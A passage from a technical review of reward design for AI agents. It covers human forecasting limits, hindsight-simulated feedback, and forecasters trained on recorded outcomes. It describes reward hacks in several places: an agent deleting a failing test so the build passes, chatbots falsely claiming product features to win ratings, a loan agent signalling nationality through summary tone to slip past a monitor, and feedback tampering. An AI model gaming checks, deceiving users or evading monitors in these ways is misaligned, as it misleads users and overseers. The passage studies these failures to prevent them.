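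Developers can also influence what raters take into account. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people judge by partial return or by regret. Showing people the calculated value of either measure worked, but this requires knowing the true reward function. Training people beforehand also worked for both measures, though in a follow-up with a new task it no longer worked for one of them, perhaps because people were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not in others. These experiments used simple driving tasks, not conversations.

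For language models, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues from 2024 and 2025, in which people changed their ratings when they believed the ratings would train a system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the model norms they wanted it to have. Such raters are thinking ahead about the model's general behaviour rather than about how one reply will affect the conversation. Buyl and colleagues found in 2025 that raters also have a lot of freedom in interpreting principles such as helpfulness, and often interpret them differently. Comparisons of whole conversations would show more directly how much weight raters give to later turns, but as far as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues know, developers don't yet use them widely in training.

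## How far ahead people can judge an action

Human feedback often contains a forecast, which may be wrong. There is little direct evidence on how well people can score a single step of an agent's work by its later value. The nearest evidence comes from forecasting studies, field experiments and board games, and it concerns three different abilities.

People can forecast events, such as whether a build will break again within a month. They can forecast the effect of an intervention, such as how many failures a team will avoid if the agent finds the cause now. They can also rank options, for example by putting finding the cause above patching the symptom.

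A foresight reward depends mainly on how well the overseer ranks actions, because an error that is the same for every action doesn't change what the agent learns. Someone who forecasts events well may still rank actions badly, since they can predict failures very well without knowing how to prevent them. Sometimes the overseer also has to judge how much better one action's later results will be. In the failing build, they have to see that the 3 extra points that finding the cause brings later outweigh the 1 point the patch earns at once.

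### Forecasting events

Good evidence on long-range forecasts is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a well-designed experiment on such forecasts takes at least ten years, and that people arguing about the subject tend to pick a few old forecasts that suit their case.

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and changes to national borders. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022.

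The table shows Brier scores, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The base-rate column shows the score for forecasting the same probability in every case, equal to how often such events occurred. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

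| Question | Base rate | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with the horizon, partly because more happens in 25 years than in 5, so it is fairer to compare the forecasts with the base rate. On borders, people's errors were smaller than the base rate's by about a third at ten years but only by about an eighth at 25. The nuclear specialists' errors were smaller by two-thirds at ten years and still by half at 25.

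Ranking depends mostly on whether people can tell the cases apart. Nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that changed status within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. The corresponding averages for border specialists were 37% and 14%, and they did no better than people without their expertise.

People can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, but this is weak evidence about how far ahead overseers can judge an action. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The nuclear result rests on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of success. Telling Pakistan from Brazil is also easier than telling apart two actions in the same situation, because the actions share most of the circumstances that will determine the result.

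The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. If an event has a probability *f* of happening in each period, independently of the others, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

Most people who gave a probability of 10% or more for the first five years gave lower probabilities for 10 and 25 years than this formula implies. An overseer with the same habit would overrate a patch that leaves a build with a 5% chance of failing each month, which amounts to a 71% chance of at least one failure over two years.

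Forecasts over shorter periods have been studied with far more data. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues analysed a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Some people were consistently better than others. Those who had training in probability, worked in teams, thought for longer or revised their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead.

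A MONA overseer can use only some of these advantages. Tournament forecasters revise their estimates as news arrives, but the overseer must set a foresight reward without using information about what the action led to.

### Forecasting the effect of a change

To predict what a change will do, people have to compare the world with the change to the world without it, but they normally see only one of the two. Experiments that assign the change at random provide the missing comparison.

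Technology companies run many such experiments on their websites. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009) reported in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* that only about a third of the ideas the company tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. The teams had thought all these ideas worth building, so they often failed to predict even whether a change would help. But we can't tell from this figure how well they ranked ideas, because the ideas they rejected might have done worse.

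DellaVigna and Pope (2018) tested ranking more directly in *Predicting Experimental Results*. They asked 208 academic experts to predict how much effort people would put into a simple task under 15 different schemes of pay or encouragement. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual experts' forecasts. Experts predicted the amount of effort more accurately than non-experts, but were no better at ranking the schemes.

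People predicted less well in a larger study of exercise. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, tested 54 four-week programmes on about 61,000 members of a gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%, but outside judges failed to predict which would work best. This may be because many of the gym programmes had similar effects, while some of the pay schemes in the other study differed a great deal. The successive steps of an agent's work are often more like the gym programmes, with only small differences between their effects.

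The experiment closest to an agent's everyday work is a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in software projects where they had an average of five years' experience. The trial randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to cut completion time by 24%, but it increased it by 19%. After finishing, they still believed that AI had cut it by 20%.

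These experienced developers were judging a choice within their own field, and the results arrived quickly, yet on average they got even the direction of the effect wrong. But the finding applies only to the tools of early 2025. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that ten of the original developers needed 18% less time with AI and that 47 new ones needed 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that a small slowdown is possible. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because many developers refused to take part without AI or withheld the tasks where they expected it to help most. An overseer's knowledge of which tools are useful can therefore go out of date within a year.

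### Ranking moves in board games

Board games come closest to scoring single steps, because a strong computer program can compare each move with the alternatives. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, did this for 20 chess grandmasters who had played both standard games, averaging three minutes per move, and blitz games, averaging 7.5 seconds. They measured in pawns how much worse each move was than the program's best move. This difference is the size of the move's negative advantage if strong play follows.

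| Average across players | Three minutes per move | 7.5 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves worse than the best | 20% | 27% |
| Size of these errors, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Loss per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Of the 20 grandmasters, 18 played worse when they had less time. Over 30 moves, the average losses add up to about 6 pawns in standard games and 11 in blitz, although the opponent's errors make up for much of this.

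Vidulich and Tsang also describe an experiment by Moxley and colleagues, who gave players five minutes per position and asked them to think aloud. Both stronger and weaker players ended up choosing better moves than the ones they first mentioned, especially in difficult positions, where players kept their first idea only about a quarter of the time. A rater who spends a few seconds on each step probably loses a good deal of accuracy.

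According to *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, players think longer in positions where further calculation is more useful. Overseers could likewise spend most of their time on steps where a wrong choice would do serious harm.

These chess studies measure the quality of choices, but not how many moves ahead people look. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, estimated this for a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. They fitted a model of how people search for a good move to each player's choices, and estimated that players looked four to six moves ahead, including the opponent's replies, or two to three of their own moves. This may be too high, because players reported lower numbers and the model often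 kept searching when further search no longer changed its choice.

Over five practice sessions, 30 players came to look about one move further ahead, and their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, in which a player overlooks something already on the board.

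In this game, players given 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move looked further ahead with the longer limits but played no better. Judging by the model, they also overlooked more features of the board, which cancelled out the benefit. The chess players were much more skilled and, in the standard games, had much more time, which may be why extra time helped them.

Games are a favourable case for human foresight because the rules never change, the whole board is visible, and players soon find out whether they have won. If people see only two or three of their own moves ahead even under these conditions, an overseer is unlikely to work out the value of one step in a fifty-step software task by imagining the remaining steps. The overseer will have to rely on rules of thumb, such as "finding the cause usually helps", much as a chess player knows that a rook is worth more than a bishop without calculating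 what either will do.

### Feedback with the benefit of hindsight

If foresight is so limited, one remedy is to show raters what happened before they rate an action. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this also makes raters harder to manipulate. When people judge advice before acting on it, they rely on expectations that the advice itself has shaped, so training on their ratings rewards advice that makes them too optimistic, even if they later regret following it.

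Liang and colleagues express this with two expected values. Let *s* be the true state of the world, for example which features a product has, and let *U* be how well things turn out for the user, who acts after the conversation:

foresight value = E[*U*], with *s* drawn from the person's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[*U*], with *s* drawn from a model of the world that has not seen the conversation

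A false claim that a product has some feature raises the foresight value if the person believes it, but it doesn't raise the hindsight value, because the product in the simulation still lacks the feature.

One experiment used chatbots to advise simulated customers. In the shopping version, the chatbot could see a table of three products and their features, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one product or none. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

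Suppose a customer wants a television with an 8K screen and none of the three available televisions has one. An honest chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing, and the utility is 0. If the chatbot claims that one of them has an 8K screen, the customer leaves satisfied, but the utility is −1. A chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings made this false claim about two televisions.

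One study collected 11,000 comparisons of pairs of conversations for each of three tasks (shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing courses). A large language model played both the customer and the rater. It judged the conversations straight away in one condition, and in the other, called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), it first saw a simulated result, such as whether a television met the customer's requirement. Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, which ended below zero in the shopping task. Training with simulated hindsight raised both.

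Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the shopping chatbots. Participants rated the service twice, before and after they learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the product.

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
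| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the result, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. Foresight rewards from these people would have done little to favour the better chatbot.

But these people were unusually poorly placed to judge, because almost all they knew about the products came from the chatbot. A rater with access to the product table could have caught the false claims without waiting for a result, and MONA allows overseers to do that kind of research. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against forecasts that rely on the agent's own account, but weaker evidence against forecasts in general. Even the hindsight value is a forecast, since a model calculates it without observing any real purchase. It resists manipulation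 because the model's information about the products doesn't come from the chatbot.

### The case for keeping foresight

Farquhar and colleagues reply that pleasing but false advice is a single-step reward hack, and that using hindsight to prevent it can bring back multi-step reward hacks. Their evidence is the loan experiment in which the agent learned to signal an applicant's nationality to a frozen copy of the model, because the copy's later decision determined the reward. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they consider it safer to keep foresight feedback and prevent single-step hacks in other ways, such as with tools that help people evaluate work they couldn't judge unaided.

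Simulated outcomes come near the unsafe end of one ranking of ways to construct an approval reward. If the overseer finishes the task in a simulator and the score becomes the reward, the agent can learn to nudge the overseer into unknowingly completing a reward hack. If the agent finishes the task in the simulator, its incentives are much like those of ordinary reinforcement learning, although it can't learn to exploit parts of the real world that the simulator leaves out.

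RLHS resembles the case where someone other than the agent finishes the task. The simulated customer makes the purchase, but the chatbot influences the decision, so training rewards any influence that leads to a good simulated result. This works well if the simulation covers everything that matters, but if it checks only the feature the customer asked about, the chatbot could learn to recommend products with faults the simulation doesn't cover.

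Neither the RLHS researchers nor the MONA researchers have tested the failure that most worries the other group. In the RLHS experiments, one purchase followed each conversation, so there was little opportunity for a reward hack that needs a long series of actions. The MONA experiments with language models didn't depend on raters who got all their facts from the agent. Both sets of results support giving the overseer information that the agent can't influence.

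Seeing the result also doesn't always correct a bad judgment. The developers in METR's trial had finished every task and still thought AI had made them faster, because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it. Similarly, a rater who sees only the result of the chosen action can't compare it with what the alternatives would have led to.

### Helping people see further

Averaging several people's forecasts is the best-tested way to improve them. Tetlock and colleagues drew random groups from their forecasters and found that larger groups were usually more accurate, though each additional person helped less. Adding people helped most with forecasts 25 years ahead. The best way to combine forecasts for 5 and 10 years ahead was a method that allowed for forecasters having different information, but a simple average was slightly better at 25 years. They suggest that specialised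 knowledge still helps over the shorter periods, and that most disagreement about the distant future is random error.

Averaging is less useful for choices between very similar actions. If people's errors are independent and equally large, the average of *n* forecasts has a typical error 1/√*n* times as large as one person's. In Camera Dropbox, ranking neighbouring states correctly 95% of the time would have required reducing the noise from 0.9 to 0.009, a hundredfold reduction that would take 10,000 independent forecasters per step. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the forecasters share.

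Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could also delegate the forecast to a prediction market or a research team. But the overseer would have to make sure the forecasters predict the right thing. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal of nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the agent would earn it by cheating. The overseer would then reward the hack without understanding it.

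The MONA researchers defend their advice to keep steps small in a companion post, arguing that a single action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation and is less likely to lead to situations that people have never seen. This is plausible, but they haven't measured how people's accuracy changes with the size of a step. Smaller steps make it easier to see what the agent has just done, but they don't bring the end of the task any closer. If an overseer splits a repair into ten steps, the value of the first still depends on what happens after the tenth.

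Steps can also be too small. In the comments on the post, one of the authors says he would let the agent take perhaps 100 actions per step if each action is only a single click. He also suggests showing the overseer the screen right after the action, which removes uncertainty about the immediate effect but makes the rest of the forecast no easier. Another commenter would also let the overseer undo an action that turns out to be an obvious mistake.

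Another proposal in the comments is to have people compare possible next steps. The rater would see a problem, an intended solution, the agent's reasoning so far and two possible next steps, and would choose the better one after AI debaters had argued for each. A debater might point out that an impressive step only rephrases something from much earlier. The rater should also prefer several steps that each make sense to one leap that nobody can follow, even if the leap is correct. This format tests the ability that foresight rewards need most, but the proposal includes no experimental results.

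Overseers could also break a forecast into parts. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both see an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other puts survival at 90% and the bomb, if the regime survives, at 20%. They agree on the overall forecast but disagree widely on both parts, and they might correct each other if they compared their reasoning. Tetlock and colleagues proposed this kind of exchange but did not test it.

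The same thing can happen in the failing build. Suppose finding the cause is worth 1 if the agent wastes the diagnosis. One rater thinks the agent has a 20% chance of using it well and that good use would be worth 5. Another thinks the chance is 80% but that good use would be worth only 2. Both raters value finding the cause at 1.8, so the average is also 1.8, and they prefer the patch, which is worth 3. But if the first rater is right about the value of good use and the second is right about its probability, finding the cause is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, and the agent should do that instead.

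## Forecasting models trained on realised outcomes

People can rarely work out the value of an early step by imagining all the later ones, but a computer can record thousands of runs and how each ended. A forecaster trained on these records often ranks actions well, though it also learns to predict the good results that earlier runs got by cheating.

### Building a forecaster from recorded runs

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, gives a simple recipe with three stages. In the first stage, the agent attempts each of many tasks several times, so that the same situations recur, and a program records every state, action and result. For each action in each state, the program averages the results of all the runs that passed through that point:

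Q̂(s, a) = average return of the recorded runs that took *a* in *s*

If four runs took the same action in the same state and three of them succeeded, the estimate is 0.75. In the second stage, a language model learns to predict these averages from the text of the state and the action, which lets it score actions that never occurred in the records. In the third stage, the agent trains on the predictions, Q, and learns the policy that maximises

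E[Q(s, a)] − β × (difference from the previous policy)

where β sets how strongly training holds the agent back. Like Kakade and Langford's gradual changes of policy, this keeps the agent close to situations where the forecasts are reliable.

The third stage is one-step training, as in MONA, except that the scores come from observed results.

Choudhury tested the method, which he calls AgentPRM, on a text game in which the agent does household jobs such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A small model with 3 billion parameters initially succeeded in 64.9% of unfamiliar games. Its success rate rose to 73.9% after one round of recording, fitting and training, 85.8% after the second and 88.1% after the third. The much larger GPT-4o, given the same instructions but not this training, succeeded in 65.7%.

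Researchers used this approach in mathematics before applying it to agents. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) scored each step of a solution without human labels, by having a model continue from that step several times and checking whether it reached the correct answer. Training on these scores raised one model's accuracy on school maths problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. In *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024), a fixed model continues an agent's task from each step, and the average result becomes the step's reward. Farquhar and colleagues say their ban on using observed consequences rules out methods such as *Math-Shepherd*.

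### Promise and progress

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, use the same name for a different method. Their forecaster has to get two things right. An action's promise is the chance of success after it, which is the action value Q. Its progress is how much it changed that chance, which is the advantage. In their tasks, only the last step brings a reward and every action has a predictable effect, so a state is worth exactly as much as the action that led to it. Progress is therefore the difference between two successive action values:

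A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Let Mₜ be the forecaster's prediction at step *t* and Q̂ₜ the target value from the records. Training minimises

½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β[(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

The first term penalises errors in promise, and the second penalises errors in progress. Here β is only the weight of the second term, and it was 1 in the experiments. Suppose the targets for two successive steps are 0.4 and 0.6, so the progress is 0.2. Predictions of 0.5 and 0.5 are each off by 0.1, and the progress between them is zero. Predictions of 0.5 and 0.7 are also each off by 0.1, but the progress between them is 0.2, so the second term is zero.

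Foresight rewards depend on ranking the actions available in a state. A forecaster that correctly predicts how much progress each action makes also ranks them correctly, because they all follow the same previous step.

Xi and colleagues tested the forecaster by using it to guide a search. At each step, a 3-billion-parameter agent proposed eight ways to continue each of its eight best partial runs, and the forecaster chose which eight to keep. The table compares the forecaster with a model trained to judge only finished runs and a model trained on promise alone.

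| Task | Finished runs only | Promise only | Promise and progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a product from an online shop | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| Following instructions in a grid world | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Crafting items from ingredients | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

The scores are success rates in percent, except in the grid world, where they are average rewards. Each test had only about a hundred tasks, so the small difference in the grid world means little, but the other two differences are large.

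These results show that the forecaster can help choose between steps while an agent is working, but not what an agent learns when every step earns the forecaster's score. Xi and colleagues trained agents with reinforcement learning, but used only the forecaster's score for the final step as the reward. Choudhury's experiment is closer to a foresight reward.

In both studies, the test environment determined whether the agent had succeeded, so the agent had little opportunity to cheat. When measurement is that reliable, there is little reason to avoid outcome-trained forecasters. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most valuable where evaluations of outcomes are imperfect.

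The forecaster can be wrong even when outcomes are measured reliably. In one of Choudhury's runs, the success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while the predicted reward kept rising, because the agent had found actions that the forecaster overrated. Choudhury also trained several forecasters on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree about such actions, but the rewards they predicted all rose.

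### How a reward hack gets into the forecast

A more accurate forecaster doesn't help if the recorded results are misleading. In the failing build, suppose the records measure success by the automatic checks the build later passes. Patching the symptom averages 3 and finding the cause averages 5, as before. But some of the recorded runs began by rearranging the file that lists the tests, which does no harm and achieves nothing. In half of these runs, the agent later deleted the failing test from the list, so the build passed every check and the run scored 10. The other half scored 1, which makes the average for rearranging the file 5.5.

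The average for rearranging the file is therefore 5.5, and a forecaster that fits the records well will predict 5.5. One-step training compares this with 3 and 5, so the agent learns to rearrange the file. At the next step, the forecaster predicts 10 for deleting the test and 1 for leaving it, so the agent learns to delete it.

The two steps together are a multi-step reward hack. Training followed the one-step rules, since it never credited the first step with the reward for the second. But the forecaster had learned from average outcomes, so its forecast for the first step already included that later reward. This did not require anyone to notice the deleted test or understand why rearranging the file leads to reward. An engineer scoring the rearrangement in advance would have seen no use in it and given it a low score.

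Further rounds of training make the problem worse. Once the agent has learned both steps, nearly every new run that rearranges the file goes on to delete the test, so the average in the new records approaches 10. Refitting the forecaster after each round is policy iteration, which moves towards the best policy for the measured reward. If that policy is a hack, the agent learns it, as it would under ordinary reinforcement learning.

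A rare hack may not change what the agent does at first. If only one in five of the runs that rearranged the file had deleted the test, the average would be 2.8, and the agent would still find the cause. But some forecasters are trained with more lenient labelling rules. In the version of the *Math-Shepherd* method that Xi and colleagues used for comparison, a model continues from each step 16 times, and the step counts as a success if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 5% chance of finding a hack, the chance that at least one of the 16 finds one is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

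### The Loan Application experiment

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated a leak of this kind in an experiment where Gemini 1.5 Flash decided on loan applications using its own summaries. The reward was 1 if the decision matched the recorded answer and −1 if it didn't.

The researchers generated the applications and built a bias into the answers. They started with a fair rule, accepting applicants whose income exceeded their expenses, and then reversed 30% of the answers at random. Finally, they made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English. A decision based on income and expenses therefore matches the answer 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A decision based on nationality always matches and receives a reward of 1. The researchers wanted the fairer behaviour, so an average well above 0.4 is a warning sign in this experiment.

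A second copy of the model penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent soon avoided almost all penalties but still scored above 0.4. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, keeping even the recorded answer the same. The agent's reward dropped sharply, which showed that nationality was driving its decisions. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

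The researchers then kept the one-step training and changed only the source of approval for the summary. In one version, a language model rated the summary. In the other, a frozen copy of the agent's original model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval. Nationality still did not influence the agent's decisions when approval came from the rater, but it did again with the frozen copy, through the tone of the summaries.

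A further test suggests why using a frozen copy isn't enough, even though the agent can't agree on a code with a model that never learns. The researchers gave the frozen copy summaries by agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and compared its rewards with the agents' own. Early in training, the agents had only a small advantage over the frozen copy, so their hack relied mainly on how the original model already reacted to a summary. Later, they developed signals that they could read better than the frozen copy could. Freezing the reader prevents only this later hack.

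The comparison has two limits as evidence about forecasters. The rater looked only for references to nationality, so its good result doesn't show that a more ambitious rater would be safe. The researchers also used the frozen copy's results directly, without fitting a forecaster to them. A forecaster fitted to those results would probably reward the same differences in tone if it could detect them.

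### From delegated predictors to ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval. In the first two, the overseer makes the prediction. The other four rely increasingly on other predictors or on actual results.

| Source of approval | Who finishes the task | Hacks that can earn approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3. A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or research team | Nobody | Hacks that the predictor foresees but doesn't report |
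| 4. Simulated outcomes with the overseer's policy | The overseer, in a simulator or the real environment | Hacks that the overseer completes without realising it |
| 5. Simulated outcomes with the agent's policy | The agent, in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| 6. Recreated ordinary reinforcement learning | The agent, in the real environment | Any hack |

The frozen copy in the loan experiment is an example of the fourth method, with a model in the overseer's place. Farquhar and colleagues note that a developer could just as well run ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator as use the fifth method. MONA has no benefit left under the sixth. They expect safety to fall and measured reward to rise as approval depends more on outcomes, but they leave testing this across the whole list to others.

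The safety of an outcome-trained forecaster depends on whose runs it learned from, so it has no fixed place on the list. If it learned from careful engineers' runs, it is close to the fourth method. If it learned from the agent's own runs in the real environment, and developers refit it after every round of training, it is a slower version of the sixth.

### Heath's pilot study

For his March 2026 pilot study in Camera Dropbox, Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled runs. Given the time, state and action, one predicted the probability that the run would end in the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would end in the hack. The reward for an action was the first probability minus the second.

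The best agent never hacked but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. Its average return under the ideal reward was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 of an agent that wanders for all 50 steps and achieves nothing.

This is very weak evidence that learned overseers are safe. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, whereas the agents with exact approval trained for about a million. The hack requires blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes, so an agent that can seldom push in one box is unlikely to manage it. Heath makes this point and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak for the agent to learn anything from them. Most configurations were run only once, so chance may have affected the results. Longer runs with several random seeds would show whether the agent eventually learns the task, the hack or neither.

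Even a longer experiment of this design would not test the leak, because the second classifier learned from data that identified the hacks, and its output counted against an action. The equivalent in the failing build would be for someone to mark every recorded run in which the agent deleted the test. A developer who could do that reliably would have much less need for MONA. To test the leak, researchers would have to train the forecaster on the flawed reward alone, which is higher for two boxes than for one.

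### Learning only from trusted runs

One possible remedy is to train the forecaster only on runs by people or models that don't cheat. If the engineers in the records never delete a failing test, runs that begin by rearranging the file will average about 1, so the agent will have no reason to begin that way. The forecast then describes the value of the engineers' way of working, so the agent can still improve on them by one step.

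The loan experiment shows that the developer has to choose the trusted policy carefully. The frozen copy had no training in cheating, yet it responded to the tone of summaries that another agent had written. A policy can behave well on its own and still be easy to influence, so the developer has to trust how it reacts to anything the agent might show it.

A fitted forecaster may have an advantage here over running the trusted policy forward each time. If trusted people wrote all the summaries in its training data and nobody refits it later, that data won't include the results of the agent's own summaries, so the forecaster can't learn that a new signal works. But it may already have learned a similar signal, because people's tone can also reveal what they know about an applicant. It also has no data on situations that only the new agent gets into, so its errors there could be large.

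Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath tested a forecaster of this kind. Heath lists approval based on simulated runs under the overseer's policy as future work. *Watch Every Step!* uses a fixed policy to finish the agent's tasks, but does so to locate errors precisely without paying for human labels.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the related problem of an agent's action interfering with the feedback about that action. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to evaluate the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the evaluated action.

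Suppose an agent can work honestly, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 10 to any feedback that arrives during that step. If the overseer rates the action the agent carries out, honest work scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, if the agent tampers half the time, tampering raises the feedback about either action by 5 on average. Honest work then scores 6 and tampering scores 5, so the agent learns to work honestly.

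The general proof follows the same reasoning. The average update for the queried action *k* is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k | s)]

where δ is the true approval, *c* is the amount that tampering adds and ∇log π(k | s) is the direction that makes *k* more likely. The last term splits into a product because the action carried out, which determines *c*, is independent of *k*. As in COACH, an amount that is the same for every action has no effect on the average update, so the tampering drops out.

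In a simulated 3D world, agents trained in the standard way tampered with their feedback, while the decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did their tasks well. But the proof assumes that tampering changes the feedback for every query by the same amount and that the underlying approval is accurate. The experiments met the second assumption by using computed approval that already accounted for long-term consequences.

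An outcome-trained forecaster that has learned a hack violates the second condition. It predicts 5.5 for rearranging the test file whatever the agent is doing at the time, so asking about a separate action doesn't remove the error. Decoupled approval could still protect such a forecaster from live interference, such as an agent editing its scores. Uesato and colleagues did not test decoupled approval with forecasters trained on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues describe the frozen copy in their loan experiment as conceptually related to decoupled approval, and the hack returned in that experiment.

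### Forecasters trained on world events

A forecaster could instead learn from events that no agent in training can influence, such as elections and court decisions. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a 32-billion-parameter language model in this way. For each of 5,120 questions, the model saw only news from before a cutoff date and gave a probability *p* that some event would happen. A separate model then looked up the result in later news, without seeing the forecast. The reward was

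y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% earns −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. With this rule, the model maximises its expected reward by giving the probability it considers correct.

On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, to 0.179. An untrained model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. With training, the average gap between the smaller model's stated probabilities and how often events happened fell from 22 to 10 percentage points. The forecasts were made a few days to several weeks ahead.

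Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved this kind of training into real time in *FutureWorld*. Every evening, their system gave three small models 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The models searched the web and made forecasts, and the system rewarded them the following evening. Their forecasts generally improved over eight days of training. However, the system discarded questions that had no available answer by the following evening, on average 35.65% of them, so the models learned mainly from events with prompt and clear results. The models could also look up prediction markets, so they may have partly learned to find other people's forecasts.

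These records contain no reward hacks by the agent in training. But neither team used its forecaster to reward the steps of an agent's work, so the remedy is untested for this purpose. One reason to doubt that skill at forecasting world events will carry over to this use is that the records never show what a different action would have led to. A model that forecasts events well may therefore still rank actions badly, just as a person may.

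Clean training data also can't make up for a badly chosen question. If the overseer asks whether the build will pass its later checks, a very good forecaster may foresee that the agent will delete the failing test, and correctly give a high probability. The overseer would then reward the hack, as it would if it used a prediction market whose traders had noticed the hack. A better question would be whether an engineer who later inspected the whole repair would find the fault gone. The news doesn't report such answers, so someone would have to carry out real inspections to train and test the forecaster.

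Training on outcomes is also an inefficient way to improve forecasting. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined 150 attempts by leading AI systems to answer 30 forecasting questions. Attempts with mistakes such as overstated evidence or unsupported changes in probability were correct about as often as attempts without detected mistakes. They therefore had another language model score the forecaster's searches, evidence and reasoning against a checklist, without showing it the outcomes. Training on these scores improved a 35-billion-parameter model's Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on one set of 229 questions, compared with 0.184 for GPT-5.5. Gamed results can't affect the rewards under this method, but the forecaster learns whatever reasoning the judging model scores highly.

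## Language models as judges of an action's long-term value

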